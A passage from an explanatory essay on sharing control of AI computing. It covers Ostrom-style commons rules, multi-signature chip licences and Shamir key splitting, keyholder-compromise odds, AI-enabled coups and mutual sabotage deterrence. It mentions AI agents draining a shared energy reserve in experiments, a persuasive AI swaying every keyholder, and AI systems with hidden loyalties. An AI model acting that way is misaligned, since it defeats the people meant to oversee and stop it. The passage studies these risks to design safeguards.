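| Large systems built up from smaller ones | Limits for each site, company and country |

The experiments lacked many of these conditions. In the compute-request game, the penalty fell on everyone, including agents that had asked for little. The agents that drained the shared energy reserve could not discuss rules or punish anyone. Borah's king faced no limit and no penalty.

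Rehm's agents had much more of what Ostrom described, including votes, monitoring and fines. They still failed when the lake could not feed them all, because good rules that can prevent waste do not increase the supply.

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation built around three of Ostrom's conditions: monitoring, graduated penalties and collective choice. Agents could inspect one another and give up a little of their own payoff to punish anyone who took too much. In a trial that used simple programs instead of language models, cooperation faded after the researchers switched off punishment in the 15th round. This matches findings about people and suggests that a system of shared chips would need lasting enforcement.

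Ostrom's communities also had advantages that AI systems may lack. Their members usually expected to need the same forest or fishery for the rest of their lives, while an AI system whose developer will replace it within months has less reason to care about next year's supply. The members also couldn't multiply overnight, as AI systems might by copying themselves.

### Locks that need several keys

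Whoever can override the rules about shares is in the position of Borah's king. Requiring several parties to approve an override would divide that power. The metered chip licences Aguirre proposes in Keep the Future Human could work this way if each permission needed several signatures.

Suppose the lock needs permission from any three of five keyholders. The manufacturer gives each chip five public codes, one for each holder, and each holder keeps a matching secret key. To let the chip continue, a holder signs a message that states the chip it is for, the amount of computing it allows and a serial number. The chip checks each signature against the public codes and runs only if at least three different holders have signed. The serial number prevents anyone from reusing an old permission.

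Another method splits a single secret key into pieces. The cryptographer Adi Shamir showed in 1979 how to do this so that any three pieces reveal the key but two reveal nothing. Suppose the key is 7. Its owner chooses a curve that has a height of 7 at x = 0, such as

y = 7 + 2x + x²

and gives the five holders the heights at x = 1 to x = 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Three points are enough to determine a curve of this type. The first three holders, for instance, can calculate 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. Two holders cannot, because curves through their two points can have any height at x = 0. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic that hides the key completely.

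Splitting a key would suit encrypted model weights, since nobody could read the weights until three holders agreed. But once they agree, the complete key exists on some computer, and whoever controls that computer could copy it. Separate signatures avoid this problem.

Both methods can fail if someone bypasses the lock. A company that can change the chip's software could make the chip ignore the signatures, so a software update should need as many signatures as a permission to run. Replacing a keyholder should need the same number.

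Such locks could also give a government a great deal of power over computing. Aguirre accepts that in a single country his scheme would look much like nationalising computation, but he considers this far safer than a merger between the government and the leading AI companies, which would give the government direct control of the most powerful systems.

### How many keys should a lock need?

Suppose that each of the five holders has a 10% chance of coming under someone else's control through theft, bribery or persuasion, and that these events are independent. An attacker who controls enough holders can run the system without proper permission. An attacker who controls enough of them can also stop it by refusing to sign. If the lock needs k signatures, the chance that an attacker can run the system is

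P = Σ (5 choose i) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9⁵⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to 5

| Signatures needed | Chance an attacker can run the system | Chance an attacker can stop the system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three of five keys to run a system is much safer than requiring any one, but only if the key holders fail independently. If each holder has a 10% chance of being compromised and all five always fail together, an attacker can run the system 10% of the time, however many keys it requires. If the holders are otherwise independent but there is a 2% chance of an event that compromises them all at once, an attacker can get three keys about 2.8% of the time, and the shared event accounts for most of that risk.

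Holders could fail together if, for example, they store their keys with the same company, answer to the same government, or ask copies of one AI model whether to sign. A system that is very good at persuasion could also convince all five holders with the same argument. Holders from different countries, with different equipment and advisers, would probably be more independent.

One party might also secretly hold several keys. The 2012 review of Sybil attacks describes a similar weakness in file storage, where copies of a file meant for several machines all end up on one without being detected. A lock could fail in the same way if three of its five keyholders were front companies for one owner. Keyholders therefore need verified identities as much as AI agents do.

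### Should several have to agree, or may anyone stop it?

Giving every holder the right to stop a system is the same as requiring all five signatures. This almost rules out unauthorised use, but in the example it also gives an attacker a 41% chance of being able to shut the system down. An honest holder might also block the system by mistake or to win concessions.

The better rule depends on which failure would do more harm. Given the chances in the table, a fourth signature is worth requiring only if an unauthorised run would do more than nine times as much damage as a wrongful shutdown, and a fifth only if it would do more than 729 times as much. A new training run that might produce a dangerous system can usually wait, so giving everyone a veto seems reasonable. For a system that hospitals use every day, three signatures would be better.

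The rule could also let any one holder pause a system for a day, but require three holders to agree to keep it off for longer. It could limit how often each holder may pause the system, so that a hostile holder couldn't do so every day. Services that people depend on would still need a backup during the pause.

### Who can stop an AI system in 2026?

Companies and governments mostly hold this power on their own. SpaceXAI could switch off the chips that Anthropic rents at Colossus 1 without another party's approval. The US Commerce Department decides on licences for chip exports. The governor of Texas ordered a halt to new grid connections for data centres but left existing ones in place. OpenAI's staff decided to let the ExploitGym test continue after the alert in June, without needing outside approval.

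These powers overlap, which gives some protection if one of them fails. If a cloud provider refuses to stop a dangerous system, a court or the electricity utility might still act. But each can usually stop only part of the system, so this protection is much weaker than a lock that stops every copy unless several parties renew the system's permission to run.

Existing institutions could also lose their independence. People who seized power in the past needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and widespread refusal could defeat them. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that AI systems could replace those soldiers and officials, and they describe three dangers. The head of a company or country might command a large workforce of AI systems that obey only that person. A developer might build a secret loyalty into systems that an army or government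 later uses. Or a small group might have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at hacking, planning or designing weapons.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against using AI to seize power, inspections for hidden loyalties, and giving several groups access to the most powerful abilities. Their argument also bears on who should share control of resources. Five officials do not hold control independently if one president can dismiss them all, and three rival AI systems are not much of a safeguard if they all secretly obey the same person.

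Sharing powerful AI more widely is also risky because each additional group might misuse it. *A Narrow Path*, a plan that Aguirre also endorses, would do nearly the opposite by putting all the most advanced AI development under one international body. That would leave fewer developers to watch. But people would have a strong incentive to take control of that body, so it would need strong internal divisions of power.

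### Can countries deter one another?

Sabotage is a crude way for countries to stop a rival's AI project without holding any keys to it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). If one country seemed close to gaining overwhelming power through AI, others could begin with spying and covert interference, move on to cyberattacks on its data centres or power stations, and finally bomb them. A country that expects this has less reason to try for dominance.

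Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare this to nuclear deterrence and think it already describes the situation between the major powers. To make it more stable, they suggest that countries explain in advance what would provoke each kind of response. They also suggest building large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Mutual sabotage gives every capable country a veto, so, as with a lock that any one holder can close, one country's mistake is enough to trigger it. To illustrate with invented figures, if three countries each had a 5% chance per year of attacking because of a false alarm, the chance of at least one such attack would be about 14% per year. An attack on a nuclear-armed country's data centres could also do far more harm than a wrongful shutdown.

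Deterrence also requires each country to see what its rivals are doing. A very large new data centre is easy to spot from a satellite, but a better algorithm running in an existing one is not. A developer might also spread its work over many ordinary sites, or make progress so quickly that nobody could respond in time. A country that expects to fall behind may attack while it still can, as Goldstein argues, even if its rival has no plans for dominance.

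If chips needed licences signed by several countries, a government that feared a rival's next training run could refuse to sign instead of attacking the data centre. It would still need to know that the rival had no large stock of unlicensed chips, and the rival would have to accept that a foreign government could stop its most valuable computers.
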